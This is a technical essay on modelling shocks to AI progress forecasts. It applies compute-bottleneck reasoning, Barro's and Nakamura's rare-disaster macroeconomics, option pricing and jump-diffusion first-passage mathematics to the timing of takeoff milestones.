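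In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a CES function with ρ = −0.2 implies that unlimited AI labour on today's compute would speed up software progress by a factor of about 30. The paper's graph shows a ceiling of 32, which corresponds to equal weights on compute and labour at today's levels. These figures imply that losing half the compute today, when the elasticity of research speed with respect to compute is 0.5, would leave research at 70% of its normal speed. Near the ceiling, where labour is plentiful and compute is the only constraint, the elasticity approaches 1 and the same loss would leave research at 50%. If the loss lasted twelve months, it would set research back by 3.6 months today and by 6 months near the ceiling.

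The AI Futures Model has the same tendency. As coding becomes automated, experiment compute increasingly limits progress and further gains in coding matter less.

Automation also exposes labour to the shock, because AI researchers run on chips. Losing half the chips could then halve both experiments and AI labour, in which case the CES function gives half the research effort whatever the value of ρ. Research speed falls to 0.5^q of its previous level. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* keeps q at or below 1, because researchers working in parallel partly get in each other's way. With the exponent of 1.40 that Li and colleagues use, and AI labour proportional to chips, speed would fall to 38% of its previous level. An elasticity measured in a laboratory staffed by people is therefore likely to be too low for a shock in the middle of a takeoff.

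A halt in chip production has a slower effect. Compute stays constant, so research speed does not change on the first day, but it then falls as ideas get harder to find and no new chips arrive to compensate. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms currently improve about 3.5-fold a year. If compute is the only research input and β is about 1, that rate would fall to about 1.7-fold a year after a year of frozen compute. Over the year, software would make roughly 65% of its normal progress on a logarithmic scale. Using a single value of s for a long halt would therefore overstate the early damage or understate the late damage.

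### What happens afterwards

In a full catch-up, progress returns to the path it would have followed without the shock. This requires speed, s(t), to stay above its normal value of 1 for a while. Two years at 1.25 times normal speed makes up six lost months, and only milestones reached before the end of those two years arrive late.

If the factories survive, compute could largely catch up without extra production. METR's model assumes that the compute stock grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. If a shock destroys half the stock, the factories still add 1.6 times the original stock over the next year, bringing the total to 2.1 times the original instead of 2.6. After two years, ignoring wear, the stock is about 7% short, which puts it about one month behind its original path.

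Software also tends to catch up gradually once compute is back on its old path, because under Jones's law a laboratory that has fallen behind has easier ideas left to find. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the half-life of this adjustment is a few months, as long as compute keeps growing quickly. Operational time leaves out this effect, so it overstates the delay to more distant milestones when the inputs recover fully.

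A second possibility is that growth returns to its old rate from a lower level. This happens if the shock destroys factories in the same proportion as chips, so production also restarts from half its old level. At 2.6-fold annual growth, compute then stays 8.7 months behind its original path. If compute is the only research input, software eventually falls 8.7 months behind as well, because the entire history of inputs is delayed by that amount. The elasticity affects only how quickly the lag builds up.

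A shock may also slow progress permanently, or stop it so that a milestone is never reached. If a shock after one year permanently cuts progress to 80% of its old speed, a milestone originally 5 years away arrives one year late, and one originally 10 years away arrives 2.25 years late.

Few takeoff models offer much basis for predicting whether a shock will be followed by catch-up, lasting damage, or neither. In *GATE*, a planner who lost compute would have good reason to invest more, but the extra cost of building quickly would probably make any catch-up gradual. The standard example assumes neither catch-up nor lasting damage, and the macroeconomic record of wars and depressions provides some evidence on how often that is true.

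## Rare-disaster models from macroeconomics

Economists have about a century of data on how wars, depressions and financial collapses interrupt growth, and on how much of the lost output countries later recover. They did most of the research on these disasters to explain why shares earn so much more than government debt, but a forecaster can use the shock process without the asset-pricing theory.

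### From a stock-market puzzle to a shock process

In 1985, Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott showed that American shares had earned far more than short-term government bills. They also showed that standard models could explain only a small part of this gap, called the equity premium. Thomas Rietz suggested in 1988 that investors demand the extra return because each year there is a small chance of a collapse like the Great Depression. Mehra and Prescott replied that the idea needed historical evidence on how likely and how large such collapses were.

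Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, went looking for that evidence. In his model, output per person, Y, changes each year according to

log Y(t+1) = log Y(t) + μ + u + v

μ is trend growth, and u is ordinary noise that follows a bell curve around zero. The disaster term, v, is zero with probability e^(−p). Otherwise it equals log(1 − b), which cuts output by the fraction b. Each disaster has its own b.

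Here p is a hazard rate, like λ in the standard example, and each disaster is a level loss with no catch-up afterwards.

Over many years, disasters reduce expected annual growth by p × E(b), where p is the annual probability of a disaster and E(b) is the average loss when one occurs. In Barro's baseline, growth averages 2.5% a year if no disaster occurs and 2.0% when disasters are included, so a forecast conditional on no disaster is half a percentage point higher than an unconditional one. Disasters have a larger effect on the spread, raising the standard deviation of annual growth from 2% to 4.6%.

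A long calm period can hide the risk of rare disasters. Annual growth in the G7 economies from 1954 to 2004 passes standard tests for a normal distribution, but data going back to 1890, which include the world wars and the Depression, fail them badly. The trend in METR's time horizons covers only about six years. Even at the standard example's rate of 0.05 shocks a year, there is a 74% chance of no shocks in six years, so a smooth trend over that period is poor evidence that the hazard is low.

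### Counting disasters

Barro searched the twentieth-century national accounts of 35 countries for falls of at least 15% in real GDP per person. He measured each fall from start to finish and counted it once, however many years it lasted. He found 60 such falls in 3,500 country-years, which gives an annual disaster probability, p, of 1.7%. They ranged from 15% to 64% and averaged 29%. He left out five more that followed the world wars, because they mostly reflected cuts in military spending and, with the possible exception of Canada's, involved no fall in household spending.

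*Macroeconomic Crises since 1870* (Barro and Ursúa, 2008) extended the data back to 1870, added consumer spending and lowered the cutoff to 10%. It found 95 crises in consumption and 152 in GDP, which implies a probability of about 3.5% a year. The average crisis lasted three and a half years, and the average fall was 21–22%. Barro and Ursúa later added difficult cases such as Russia, Turkey and China. Their review of the field, *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters* (2011), counts 125 consumption disasters and 183 GDP disasters, but the annual probabilities barely change, at 3.6% for consumption and 3.7% for GDP.

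The estimated annual probability of a disaster roughly doubled between the 2006 and 2008 papers, partly because the 2008 paper used a lower cutoff. Barro calls his earlier 15% cutoff arbitrary and lists 21 more falls between 10% and 14%. Including them raises the number of disasters by 35% but the sum of the percentage losses by only about 14%.

Barro argues that the largest disasters account for nearly all of disasters' effect on share prices, and adding the 21 smaller ones leaves his predicted equity premium almost unchanged. This argument is weaker for a forecast of dates, because several small delays can add up to a large one. A forecaster can use either cutoff, but has to take the frequency and sizes of disasters from the same one. Combining the review's frequency of 3.7% a year with Barro's average fall in GDP of 29% would overstate the average annual loss of GDP by about 40%.

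The counts may still miss the worst cases, because economies almost completely destroyed by war seldom leave usable accounts. Barro and Ursua think their additions have reduced this bias but not removed it.

### Disasters that last for years and partly reverse

*Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters* (Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues, 2010) uses consumption records from 24 countries since 1890 to estimate a more realistic process than a sudden, permanent drop, which describes most wars poorly. (The figures here come from the paper's 2012 revision.) In each year of a disaster, one shock changes the long-run level of consumption, and a separate shock pushes consumption temporarily below that level. The gap then closes gradually.

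A country in a disaster has an 83.5% chance of still being in it the following year, so disasters last six years on average, with a median of four. In a typical six-year disaster, consumption falls 27% below its old path at the worst point and ends up 14% below it, so about half of the loss is temporary.

Individual disasters vary widely around this average. The estimated permanent loss is only about 7% for France in the Second World War, but 48% for South Korea, where the years from 1940 to 1960 count as one long disaster in the model. The cause may matter too. Nakamura and colleagues cite a study of 190 countries by Valerie Cerra and Sweta Saxena, who found partial recovery after civil wars but none after financial crises. If AI followed the same pattern, a collapse in investment could leave a more lasting gap than physical destruction.

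The standard example assumes no catch-up. Under exponential growth, if a recovery reversed half of the loss from a two-year stall, the lasting delay would fall to one year. A milestone 5 years away would benefit much less from such a recovery, because a typical disaster takes about six years to reach its lowest point.

The estimate of one half is not very stable. In a 2008 draft under the same title, Ursua, Steinsson and colleagues estimated an average fall of 19%, about two-thirds of it permanent. They put the chance of a disaster continuing into the next year at 47%, which implies an average length of just under two years. The same four economists later tripled that length by changing how they modelled disasters, though they again used more than a century of data from 24 countries.

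### The dispute over the equity premium

Ghosh and Julliard (2012) conclude in *Can Rare Events Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?* that rare events probably can't explain it. They re-estimated the standard model using a method that allows disasters to be more likely than their frequency in the data suggests. Even then, the model could explain the premium only if investors were implausibly averse to risk, both in the United States and in eight other rich countries. They also found that the recorded disasters are too small to explain the premium unless one strikes every 6 to 10 years, compared with every 59 years in Barro's calibration.

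They raise two other objections to explaining the premium with disasters. When they simulated histories with enough disaster risk to produce the premium, they found that economists studying the data would rarely have seen a puzzle. Disaster risk also makes it harder to explain why some shares earn more than others, since nearly all of them do badly in a crash.

Ghosh and Julliard trace the earlier success of disaster models to one shortcut, which was to treat a fall that took several years as if it had happened in one. Nakamura and colleagues agree that the shortcut matters. With sudden, permanent disasters, their model matches the premium at a risk-aversion coefficient of 3.0. The coefficient rises to 4.4 if permanent losses build up over several years, and to 6.4 once recoveries are possible as well. (A higher coefficient means that people will pay more to avoid a risk.)

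Nakamura and colleagues still defend disaster risk as an explanation for the equity premium. Ghosh and Julliard assume a simple form of preferences, whereas Nakamura and colleagues use a more general one in which bad news about future years affects share prices immediately. Prices therefore crash at the start of a disaster, when most of the fall in consumption is still to come. Nakamura and colleagues also distrust tests that depend on the exact timing of returns, because stock markets often closed during wars and governments controlled prices.

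That reply defends the theory only partly. In their own review, Barro and Ursua call a coefficient of 6 implausibly high and suggest adding other risks, such as changes in the long-run growth rate. Barro and Jin (2016) later combined such changes with disasters.

Most of this dispute does not matter to a forecaster, because it concerns how fear of disasters affects share prices, and neither side denies that the disasters happened. But the criticism of the one-year shortcut also applies to forecasting. If a disaster takes six years to unfold, only part of its damage can affect a milestone expected in two years.

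### One war counted in many countries

Of Barro's 60 disasters, 47 belong to the First World War, the Great Depression or the Second World War. These 47 are mostly the effects of three events, so the sample is smaller than pooling countries makes it look. Barro notes that counting only the three global shocks gives a rate of 3% a year. This is higher than his 1.7% because about half of the countries escaped a 15% fall in any given global shock.

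The global rate is much less certain than the pooled national rate. If the 60 falls were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval would put the national rate between 1.3% and 2.2% a year. With only three events in a century, the interval for the global rate runs from 0.6% to 8.8% a year. The chance of at least one global shock in the next five years could then be between 3% and 36%, even if the twentieth century is a fair guide to the twenty-first.

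Nakamura and colleagues build the shared shocks into their model. They estimate that a world disaster has a 3.7% chance of beginning each year, and that when one begins, each country has a 62.3% chance of entering a disaster too. A country has only a 0.6% chance per year of entering a disaster on its own. Its overall chance of entering a disaster is 2.8% a year, and about four-fifths of that risk comes from world disasters.

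| Estimate | What counts as a disaster | Probability per year |
|---|---|---|
| Barro | One country's GDP falls by 15% or more | 1.7% |
| Barro, global count | A world war or the Great Depression begins | 3% |
| Barro and Ursua | One country's GDP falls by 10% or more | 3.7% |
| Nakamura and colleagues | One country enters a consumption disaster | 2.8% |
| Nakamura and colleagues, global | A world disaster begins | 3.7% |

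The figure of 3.7% appears twice in the table with different meanings. Barro and Ursua use it for the risk to a single country, and many of those disasters happen at the same time.

Advanced chips depend on several countries at once, so an AI forecast that treats national disasters as independent will overstate how often chip supply is interrupted and understate how often all the supplier countries are hit together. Suppose the supply chain needs Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States, and each has a 2.8% annual risk of entering a disaster. If the risks were independent, at least one of the four would enter a disaster in 10.7% of years, and all four would do so in the same year about once in 1.6 million years. With the shared shocks that Nakamura and colleagues estimate, at least one enters a disaster in 5.9% of years, and all four do so in the same year about once in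 180 years.

These calculations assume that every country faces the same risk in every period. The United States, where much of frontier AI development takes place, has had no disaster since the Depression. That record is compatible with the same risk as elsewhere, though it doesn't rule out a lower one. Nakamura and colleagues calculate that a randomly chosen country would have a 12% chance of going 72 years without a disaster, and that at least one of their 24 countries would probably do so.

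### Probabilities that change over time

A constant disaster probability p can't explain why share prices swing so much. In Barro and Ursua's data, annual stock returns have a standard deviation of 32%, compared with about 6% for consumption growth. Xavier Gabaix and Jessica Wachter therefore let that probability vary over time, and Gabaix lets the severity of disasters vary too. Share prices then move whenever investors become more or less worried, even if no disaster follows.

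Worry about a disaster can also affect the real economy. François Gourio added a changing disaster probability to a business-cycle model and found that when the probability rises, investment and output fall before any disaster occurs. In AI, a chipmaker might similarly postpone a factory because war looks more likely. A takeoff model that includes only the war itself would leave out this slowdown.

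Suppose the hazard rate in the standard example is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.09 a year, instead of fixed at 0.05, and stays the same for the next five years. The overall chance of no shock in that time rises only from 78% to 79%. But a forecaster who knew the rate would put that chance at 95% if it were the low one and 64% if it were the high one. Shocks also cluster more, so the chance of two or more rises from 2.6% to 3.8%.

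During the financial crisis of 2008–2009, Barro used this kind of reasoning in *What Are the Odds of a Depression?* to estimate a roughly one in five chance that US GDP and consumption would fall by 10% or more. His estimate was higher than the long-run average because it took account of the historical link between stock-market crashes and depressions. The fall did not happen, and no country in Barro and Ursua's samples reached the 10% threshold when they extended the data to 2009. This is weak evidence against his estimate, which implied a roughly 80% chance that the US would avoid such a fall.

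### What option prices reveal

Option prices provide a more frequent measure of disaster risk. A put option gives its owner the right to sell something at a fixed price before a stated date. If the fixed price is far below today's price, the option pays only after a crash, so its price partly reflects how likely investors think a crash is. Robert Barro and Gordon Liao used this approach in a 2021 article on option pricing.

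The cost also reflects how much people dislike losing money when they are already poor. Let κ be the coefficient of risk aversion. In the simplest disaster models, a person whose consumption has fallen by a fraction b values an extra dollar (1 − b)^(−κ) times as much as before. Ignoring interest, a contract that pays one dollar if a disaster strikes this year therefore costs

price = p × (1 − b)^(−κ)

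With Barro's p of 1.7%, an average loss of 29% and a κ of 4, the price is 6.7 cents. Someone who read the price as a probability would think the risk was 6.7%, almost four times its true value. For a disaster that halves consumption, the price would be 27 cents. Economists call these inflated figures risk-neutral probabilities, because they would be accurate only if investors didn't care about risk.

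Recovering p from the price requires values for κ and b, and the dispute over the equity premium is about κ. With a κ of 6.4, the same formula would give a disaster probability of about 0.7% for a price of 6.7 cents. The more general preferences that Nakamura and colleagues use make the conversion even harder.

Studies of American stock-index options also disagree about what kind of event the prices reflect. According to Barro and Ursua's review, Tim Bollerslev and Viktor Todorov found that rare events accounted for a median premium of 5.6% a year between 1996 and 2008, which is most of the equity premium. David Backus, Mikhail Chernov and Ian Martin used options from 1987 to 2003 and found 1.4 jumps a year with an average size below 1%, which is far too frequent and too small for the jumps to be wars or depressions.

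Options on chipmakers' shares would pay out after a shock from outside the takeoff model, such as a war over Taiwan, but also after events within it, such as a disappointing year for AI sales. Bollerslev and Todorov also relied on options close to expiry, which provide little information about risks several years away. Barro and Ursua mention an alternative that avoids risk aversion altogether: Henk Berkman and colleagues track disaster risk through the number and severity of international political crises.

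### Applying the shock process to AI progress

A modeller can add Barro's disaster term, v, to a smooth takeoff model by replacing output with effective compute. The smooth model already supplies the trend and the noise. The modeller can leave out risk aversion, because it affects how disaster risk is priced, not when disasters happen or how large they are.

Upward jumps matter more in a forecast of AI takeoff dates than in Barro's model. Barro notes that they would hardly change his results, because extra consumption is worth less to people who already have plenty. A forecast of dates doesn't include preferences, so a breakthrough that brings takeoff forward by a year counts as much as a disaster that delays it by a year.

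The sizes of past economic disasters do not carry over directly to AI takeoff forecasts. A 29% loss puts an economy growing at 2.5% a year almost 14 years behind, but it puts compute about four months behind at the 2.6-fold annual growth in METR's model.

Peak-to-trough measurement also fails when growth is this fast, so losses have to be measured against trend. If compute stopped growing for a year, it would not fall, but it would end up 62% below its expected level. Barro makes a similar but smaller correction for ordinary economic growth, under which a 35% fall over five years becomes a 43% loss relative to trend.

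A national disaster need not reduce frontier compute by the same proportion, or at all. In both world wars, British consumption fell by 17%, but GDP did not fall enough to count as a disaster because the government was buying much of what the country produced. American output grew strongly during the Second World War. A future war could leave AI laboratories short of chips because an army had taken them, or it could bring the laboratories more money and chips. Conversely, an earthquake that stopped the most advanced chip factories could halt the growth of frontier compute without causing a 10% fall in any large country's GDP. The rate of shocks to AI could therefore be higher or lower than the historical disaster rate.

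The macroeconomic record is more useful for estimating how often global disruptions occur and how long they last. Suppose world disasters begin at a rate of 3.7% a year, last six years on average, and halve the speed of AI progress while they continue. If the milestone takes 5 years of undisturbed work, as in the standard example, about 17% of runs would include a disaster, and those runs would be delayed by about 1.6 years on average. The corresponding figures in the standard example are 22% and 2.3 years.

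The halving is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If the same disasters stopped AI progress completely, the affected runs would be more than six years late. If a wartime government protected its AI laboratories, there might be no delay. National accounts don't show which is more likely, so the slowdown has to be estimated from evidence about chip supply, investment and government priorities.

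## Jump-diffusion processes

A jump-diffusion process combines steady growth, small continuous fluctuations and occasional sudden jumps. Barro's disaster model has the same parts but moves in yearly steps. The continuous-time version comes from finance. For many of these processes, exact formulas describe how long it takes to reach a given level. A forecaster can use these to find the mean and spread of an arrival date without running a simulation.

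### From share prices to AI progress

The option-pricing formula that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973 assumes that a share price can move only slightly in a very short time. Merton (1976), in *Option Pricing When Underlying Stock Returns Are Discontinuous*, kept their other assumptions but let the price jump. He argued that share-price records contain far too many extreme changes for a model with constant variance and no jumps. His equation for the share price, S, is equivalent to

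dS/S = (α − λk) dt + σ dZ + (Y − 1) dN

The left-hand side is the proportional change in the price over an instant, dt. The drift, α − λk, is the steady growth rate, which equals the expected return, α, minus a correction, λk, for the average effect of jumps.

The noise term, σ dZ, represents ordinary news, which moves the price a little all the time. The total noise over t years follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ√t. Important news arrives as a Poisson process at a rate of λ a year, and each arrival multiplies the price by a random factor Y. N counts the arrivals, and k is the average of Y − 1.

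For a takeoff forecast, effective compute replaces the share price. Working in logarithms turns the multiplications into additions. If effective compute grows exponentially between shocks, dividing its logarithm by the annual growth rate converts it into years of progress, X:

X(t) = μt + σZ(t) − (all losses up to time t)

μ is the speed of progress between shocks, and each loss J is the number of years of progress a shock destroys. In the standard example, μ is 1, there is no noise, and shocks arrive at a rate of 0.05 a year. This section replaces the example's stalls with losses that follow the same exponential distribution, with a mean of 2 years. The milestone is at X = 5.

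At the 2.6-fold annual growth in METR's model, a loss of two years means destroying 85% of the compute stock. Most shocks to AI are more naturally described as stalls, but a single shock has the same effect on the arrival date whether it is modeled as a loss or a stall.

The conversion into years requires exponential growth. If the growth rate rises over time, a late loss causes a shorter delay than an early one, so the size of J would have to depend on X. The formulas below do not cover that case.

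### Arrival as a first-passage problem

The arrival date, T, is the first time that X reaches the milestone's level, W. Mathematicians call this a first-passage time. If all jumps are downward, X can only rise continuously, so it is exactly at W when it first gets there. *Exponential moments of first passage times and related quantities for Lévy processes* (2014) uses this fact for the whole class of Lévy processes without upward jumps. (In a Lévy process, changes over separate periods are independent, and periods of equal length have the same distribution of changes.)

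Insurers use the same mathematics to work out when their surplus might fall below zero, rather than when AI progress will rise to W. *The theory of scale functions for spectrally negative Lévy processes* (Kuznetsov, Kyprianou and Rivero, 2011) describes the classic insurance model, in which premiums come in steadily and claims arrive at random, often with exponentially distributed sizes.

The calculation uses the Laplace exponent, ψ, a function that summarises how the process moves. Its definition is

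E(e^(θX(t))) = e^(ψ(θ)t)

where E means the average over all possible histories and θ is any non-negative number. For the process above,

ψ(θ) = μθ + σ²θ²/2 + λ × (E(e^(−θJ)) − 1)

The slope of ψ at zero, ψ′(0) = μ − λE(J), is the average speed of progress after subtracting expected losses from shocks. The second derivative, ψ″(0) = σ² + λE(J²), is the variance that noise and shocks add each year.

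Let Φ be the inverse of ψ, so that Φ(a) is the largest value of θ for which ψ(θ) = a. A classical identity, which *First passage upwards for state dependent-killed spectrally negative Lévy processes* (2018) quotes, connects Φ to the arrival date:

E(e^(−aT)) = e^(−Φ(a)W)

Taking logarithms and differentiating once and then twice at a = 0 gives

mean of T = W / ψ′(0)

variance of T = W × ψ″(0) / ψ′(0)³

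as long as ψ′(0) is positive. The variance formula also requires losses with a finite variance, which some heavy-tailed distributions lack. Both formulas assume that one shock does not make another more likely.

In the standard example, shocks destroy an average of 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 years of progress per year, so ψ′(0) is 0.9. The average squared loss is 8, so ψ″(0) is 0.05 × 8 = 0.4. The mean arrival time is 5 / 0.9, or 5.56 years. The variance is 5 × 0.4 / 0.729 = 2.74, so the standard deviation is 1.66 years.

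Noise widens the spread without changing the mean. Setting σ to 0.5 raises the standard deviation to 2.11 years, but the mean is still 5.56.

Replacing jumps with extra noise can preserve the mean and variance of arrival time but still change the distribution substantially. In the standard example with losses and no noise, no runs reach the milestone before year 5, and 78% reach it at exactly year 5. A process with no jumps, a drift of 0.9 and σ² of 0.4 has exactly the same mean and variance of arrival time, but 42% of its runs arrive before year 5. Merton found a similar problem with options. Someone who sells options and hedges with the Black-Scholes formula earns a little extra in most periods and takes a large loss when the price jumps, and no finite variance in the formula would have prevented that loss.

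### Why losses cost more than stalls

With stalls that cannot overlap, the mean arrival time is 5.5 years and the standard deviation is 1.41 years, compared with 5.56 and 1.66 for losses. The difference comes entirely from runs with more than one shock. In the standard example, further shocks have no effect during a stall, but another shock can occur while the laboratory is recovering lost progress.

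The same process can be modeled as a queue. Mathijsen and Zwart (2016), in *Transient error approximation in a Lévy queue*, study a server that clears a backlog at a fixed speed while new customers add work. Here, the initial backlog is the five years of work before the milestone, and each loss is a new customer. A two-year loss takes an average of 2 / 0.9 = 2.22 years to clear, because further losses arrive while the laboratory makes it up. An average of 0.25 shocks occur over the five years originally needed, so the mean delay is 0.25 × 2.22 = 0.56 years instead of 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 years.

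If a shock during a stall added a second full stall after the first, stalls and losses would give identical arrival dates. A modeller therefore has to decide whether a second shock during a disruption makes it longer. The choice hardly matters at the standard shock rate but becomes important if shocks are frequent.

| Shocks per year | Stalls: mean arrival (years) | Stalls: standard deviation | Losses: mean arrival (years) | Losses: standard deviation |
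|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.5 | 1.4 | 5.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.25 | 7.5 | 3.2 | 10 | 8.9 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 4.5 | infinite | infinite |

At 0.5 shocks a year, losses destroy progress on average as fast as the laboratory makes it, so ψ′(0) is zero. Kuznetsov and colleagues explain that such a process swings ever further up and down. It eventually reaches any milestone, but the average wait is infinite. At higher rates, progress drifts downward and may never reach the milestone. The chance that it never does is 39% at 0.6 shocks a year. Non-overlapping stalls can't permanently prevent progress from reaching the milestone, because work always resumes where it stopped.

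### Upward jumps and overshoot

Some shocks speed AI progress up, such as an algorithmic breakthrough or a government that suddenly gives a laboratory several times its previous compute. An upward jump can carry progress past the milestone, and the excess is called the overshoot. The formula for the mean then becomes

mean of T = (W + average overshoot) / ψ′(0)

and the average overshoot is usually hard to calculate.

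Steven Kou proposed a solvable version in *A Jump-Diffusion Model for Option Pricing*. In his model, upward and downward jumps each follow an exponential distribution, with separate averages. Kou and Wang (2002) show in *First Passage Times of a Jump Diffusion Process* that this choice makes the overshoot manageable, because an exponential distribution has no memory. If a jump carries progress past the milestone, the excess has the same distribution as a full upward jump, however far below the milestone the jump began. Kou and Wang derive an exact expression for E(e^(−aT)) and use a fast numerical method to turn it into probabilities for each date. For most other two-sided jump distributions, a forecaster has to simulate.

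Suppose we add breakthroughs to the standard example with losses. They occur at a rate of 0.05 a year, and each adds an average of one year of progress. Average speed rises from 0.9 to 0.95. With the noise set to zero, Kou and Wang's formulas imply a 4.9% chance that a breakthrough carries progress past the milestone, so the average overshoot across all runs is about 0.049 years. The mean arrival time is 5.049 / 0.95, or 5.31 years. Ignoring the overshoot would give 5.26 years, which is too low because progress beyond the milestone doesn't shorten the time needed to reach it.

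Overshoot has a larger effect on takeoff duration. Suppose a second milestone lies one year of progress beyond the first. Of the breakthroughs that cross the first milestone, 37% also cross the second in the same jump, which makes the time between the milestones zero.

Researchers disagree about whether such jumps are likely. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will not make large discontinuous jumps as long as inputs such as compute and research effort grow fairly gradually. They rely on this assumption because it lets developers test safety methods on each generation of systems before the next arrives. They accept that progress could still be very fast in calendar time, and the assumption does not cover a sudden increase in the inputs.

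Davidson's 6% probability of a substantial discontinuity is compatible with continuity being the best guess. Spread evenly over five years, it would correspond to a hazard rate of about 0.012 a year. In Kokotajlo's idea, a new paradigm changes the slope of the trend. That would alter μ instead of adding a jump to X, so a model with several growth regimes suits it better.

### The compensator and double counting

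The correction λk in Merton's drift is called the compensator. He defines α as the total expected return, including the effect of jumps. If jumps lower the price on average, k is negative, so the drift between jumps has to be higher than α to offset them. For the same reason, growth without disasters in Barro's model is faster than average growth.

The same issue arises when a forecaster fits a trend to past AI progress and then adds negative shocks. If past shocks already slowed the fitted trend, adding new ones without raising the drift counts their average effect twice.

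Suppose the fitted trend reaches the milestone in 5 years, and past losses had already slowed that trend by 0.1 years of progress per year. The drift, or speed between shocks, must then have been 1.1 years of progress per year. With that drift, the standard example's losses bring the average speed back to 1, and the mean arrival time is 5 years. Keeping the drift at 1 counts the shocks twice and raises the mean arrival time to 5.56 years.

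Even with the correct drift, adding shocks to a trend that already reflects them makes the median arrival earlier and the late tail longer. About 80% of runs have no shock and arrive after 4.5 years, half a year earlier than the fitted trend implies. The other 20% arrive late enough that the overall mean is still 5 years, with a standard deviation of 1.41 years.

The correction should reflect the shocks that happened during the fitting period. A six-year record without a shock already shows the undisturbed speed, even if shocks arrive at a long-run rate of 0.05 a year, and raising the drift to 1.1 would make the forecast too optimistic. METR's time-horizon trend from 2019 to 2025 covers the COVID-19 pandemic and a worldwide chip shortage, so it includes whatever delay they caused, but it covers no war between major powers and no long halt in advanced chip production. A forecaster could reasonably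 add those two missing shocks to METR's trend without a compensator, but should be more careful about adding another pandemic of the same kind.

Merton's λk applies to percentage changes in the level, but forecasters usually fit trends to logarithms. For those trends, the correction is λ times the average loss in logarithms. For a shock that halves compute, the loss is 0.5 in Merton's formula and 0.69 in the logarithmic version, so using 0.5 with a logarithmic trend would double-count part of the shock.

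### An explosion made of upward jumps

Li and colleagues model AI progress as a series of upward jumps with no drift or noise. Software capability, A, stays constant until someone has a new idea, and each idea multiplies it by 1 + H, where H is random and always positive. Ideas arrive at a rate of κ × A^ε, where κ is a constant and ε is the same exponent as in the smooth model of accelerating growth. If ε is positive, ideas arrive faster as AI improves. The jump rate therefore depends on A, unlike in Merton's equation, where it is constant.

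An explosion in this model means infinitely many ideas in a finite time. Li and colleagues prove that it is certain if ε is above zero and impossible otherwise, whatever the distribution of idea sizes. Randomness therefore affects when an explosion happens but not whether it does. For example, suppose every idea doubles A, ε is 0.39 and the first idea takes 4.5 months on average. The second then takes an average of 3.4 months and the third 2.6, and the average waits for the whole infinite series of ideas add up to 19 months. If ε is zero or negative, the waits don't shrink and their sum is infinite.

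The spread of possible dates depends on how much each idea contributes. The table uses Li and colleagues' illustrative values, with the same initial log growth rate for every idea size. The smooth version of the model explodes after 16.65 months.

| Each idea multiplies A by | Mean months to explosion | 5th to 95th percentile (months) | Chance within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | almost zero |
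| 1.1 | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
| 10 | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

Many small ideas average out to almost smooth growth. With a few large ideas, the date of an explosion depends heavily on luck, so both early and late dates become more likely.

Idea sizes can also vary. If log(1 + H) follows an exponential distribution, H has a heavy-tailed Lomax distribution, and the time to explosion follows a Gamma distribution exactly. A Gamma distribution with a whole-number shape parameter n is the distribution of the sum of n independent exponential waits with the same mean. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a shape parameter of 7, which gives a mean time to explosion of 19.4 months and a standard deviation of 7.3 months, or 38% of the mean. With equal-sized ideas and the same mean number of waits, the standard deviation would be 28% of the mean. They prove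 that, for a given mean, equal sizes make the date as predictable as possible.

### Uncertainty as the date approaches

In Li and colleagues' model, forecasts become more precise in absolute terms as an event gets closer, but their relative uncertainty stays the same. Suppose each idea doubles A and a forecaster knows every parameter. The average time left is then always 4.2 times the current expected wait for an idea, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are 2.1 and 7.1 times that wait. The range between those percentiles is about 10 to 32 months when the wait is 4.5 months, and 2 to 7 months when the wait is one month. The relative uncertainty is 37% in both cases because the remaining process follows the same pattern as the whole, only faster.

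For planners, the current doubling time is more useful than a calendar date. Li and colleagues calculate that a response that takes 12 months to prepare must start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months to have a 95% chance of being ready in time. In their illustration, the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, so it would already be too late to start that response.

When shocks arrive at a constant rate, relative uncertainty (the standard deviation divided by the mean) grows as the milestone approaches. In the standard example with losses, it rises from 30% when 5 years of work remain to 67% when 1 year remains. The standard deviation falls from 1.66 to 0.74 years, but the mean falls faster.

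Uncertainty about ε affects the late tail more than random timing does. In the smooth version of the model, the time to explosion is proportional to 1/ε, so a value just above zero makes the wait extremely long. If ε could lie anywhere near zero, the chance of waiting longer than t eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, so doubling t only halves it. The mean wait is then infinite, even though an explosion is certain for every positive ε.

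Li and colleagues illustrate this with the smooth version, using a range of returns to research that matches one published 90% interval. If an explosion happens, the median wait is 17 months, but the wait has a 15% chance of exceeding 5 years and a 7% chance of exceeding 10. If the parameters were known, random timing would produce an exponential tail, which is much thinner. Uncertainty about one exponent can therefore give a takeoff forecast a long late tail, even without wars or supply failures.

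Li and colleagues say that their numbers are not empirical forecasts of AI development. They also do not claim that their results are robust to negative shocks. Their model leaves out compute and data, and they have no direct way to measure the size of an idea.

The proof that an explosion is certain would fail if shocks could be negative, because a long run of losses could push A so low that new ideas arrive too slowly to make up for them. This is very unlikely with the illustrative numbers. If shocks arrived at a rate of 0.05 a year and each destroyed half of A, capability would have to fall more than 20,000-fold before losses outpaced growth. Shocks are more likely to delay the explosion than prevent it, and at that rate the chance of one within 19 months is about 8%.

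### What the data can support

Jump models need more data than AI forecasters have. At a rate of 0.05 shocks a year, a six-year record would usually contain no shocks, but this would also happen 5% of the time at 0.5 a year. At the higher rate, shocks that each set progress back by an average of two years would cancel all progress. To estimate a rate of 0.05 a year to within about 50%, a forecaster would need around 16 shocks, or 320 years of data.

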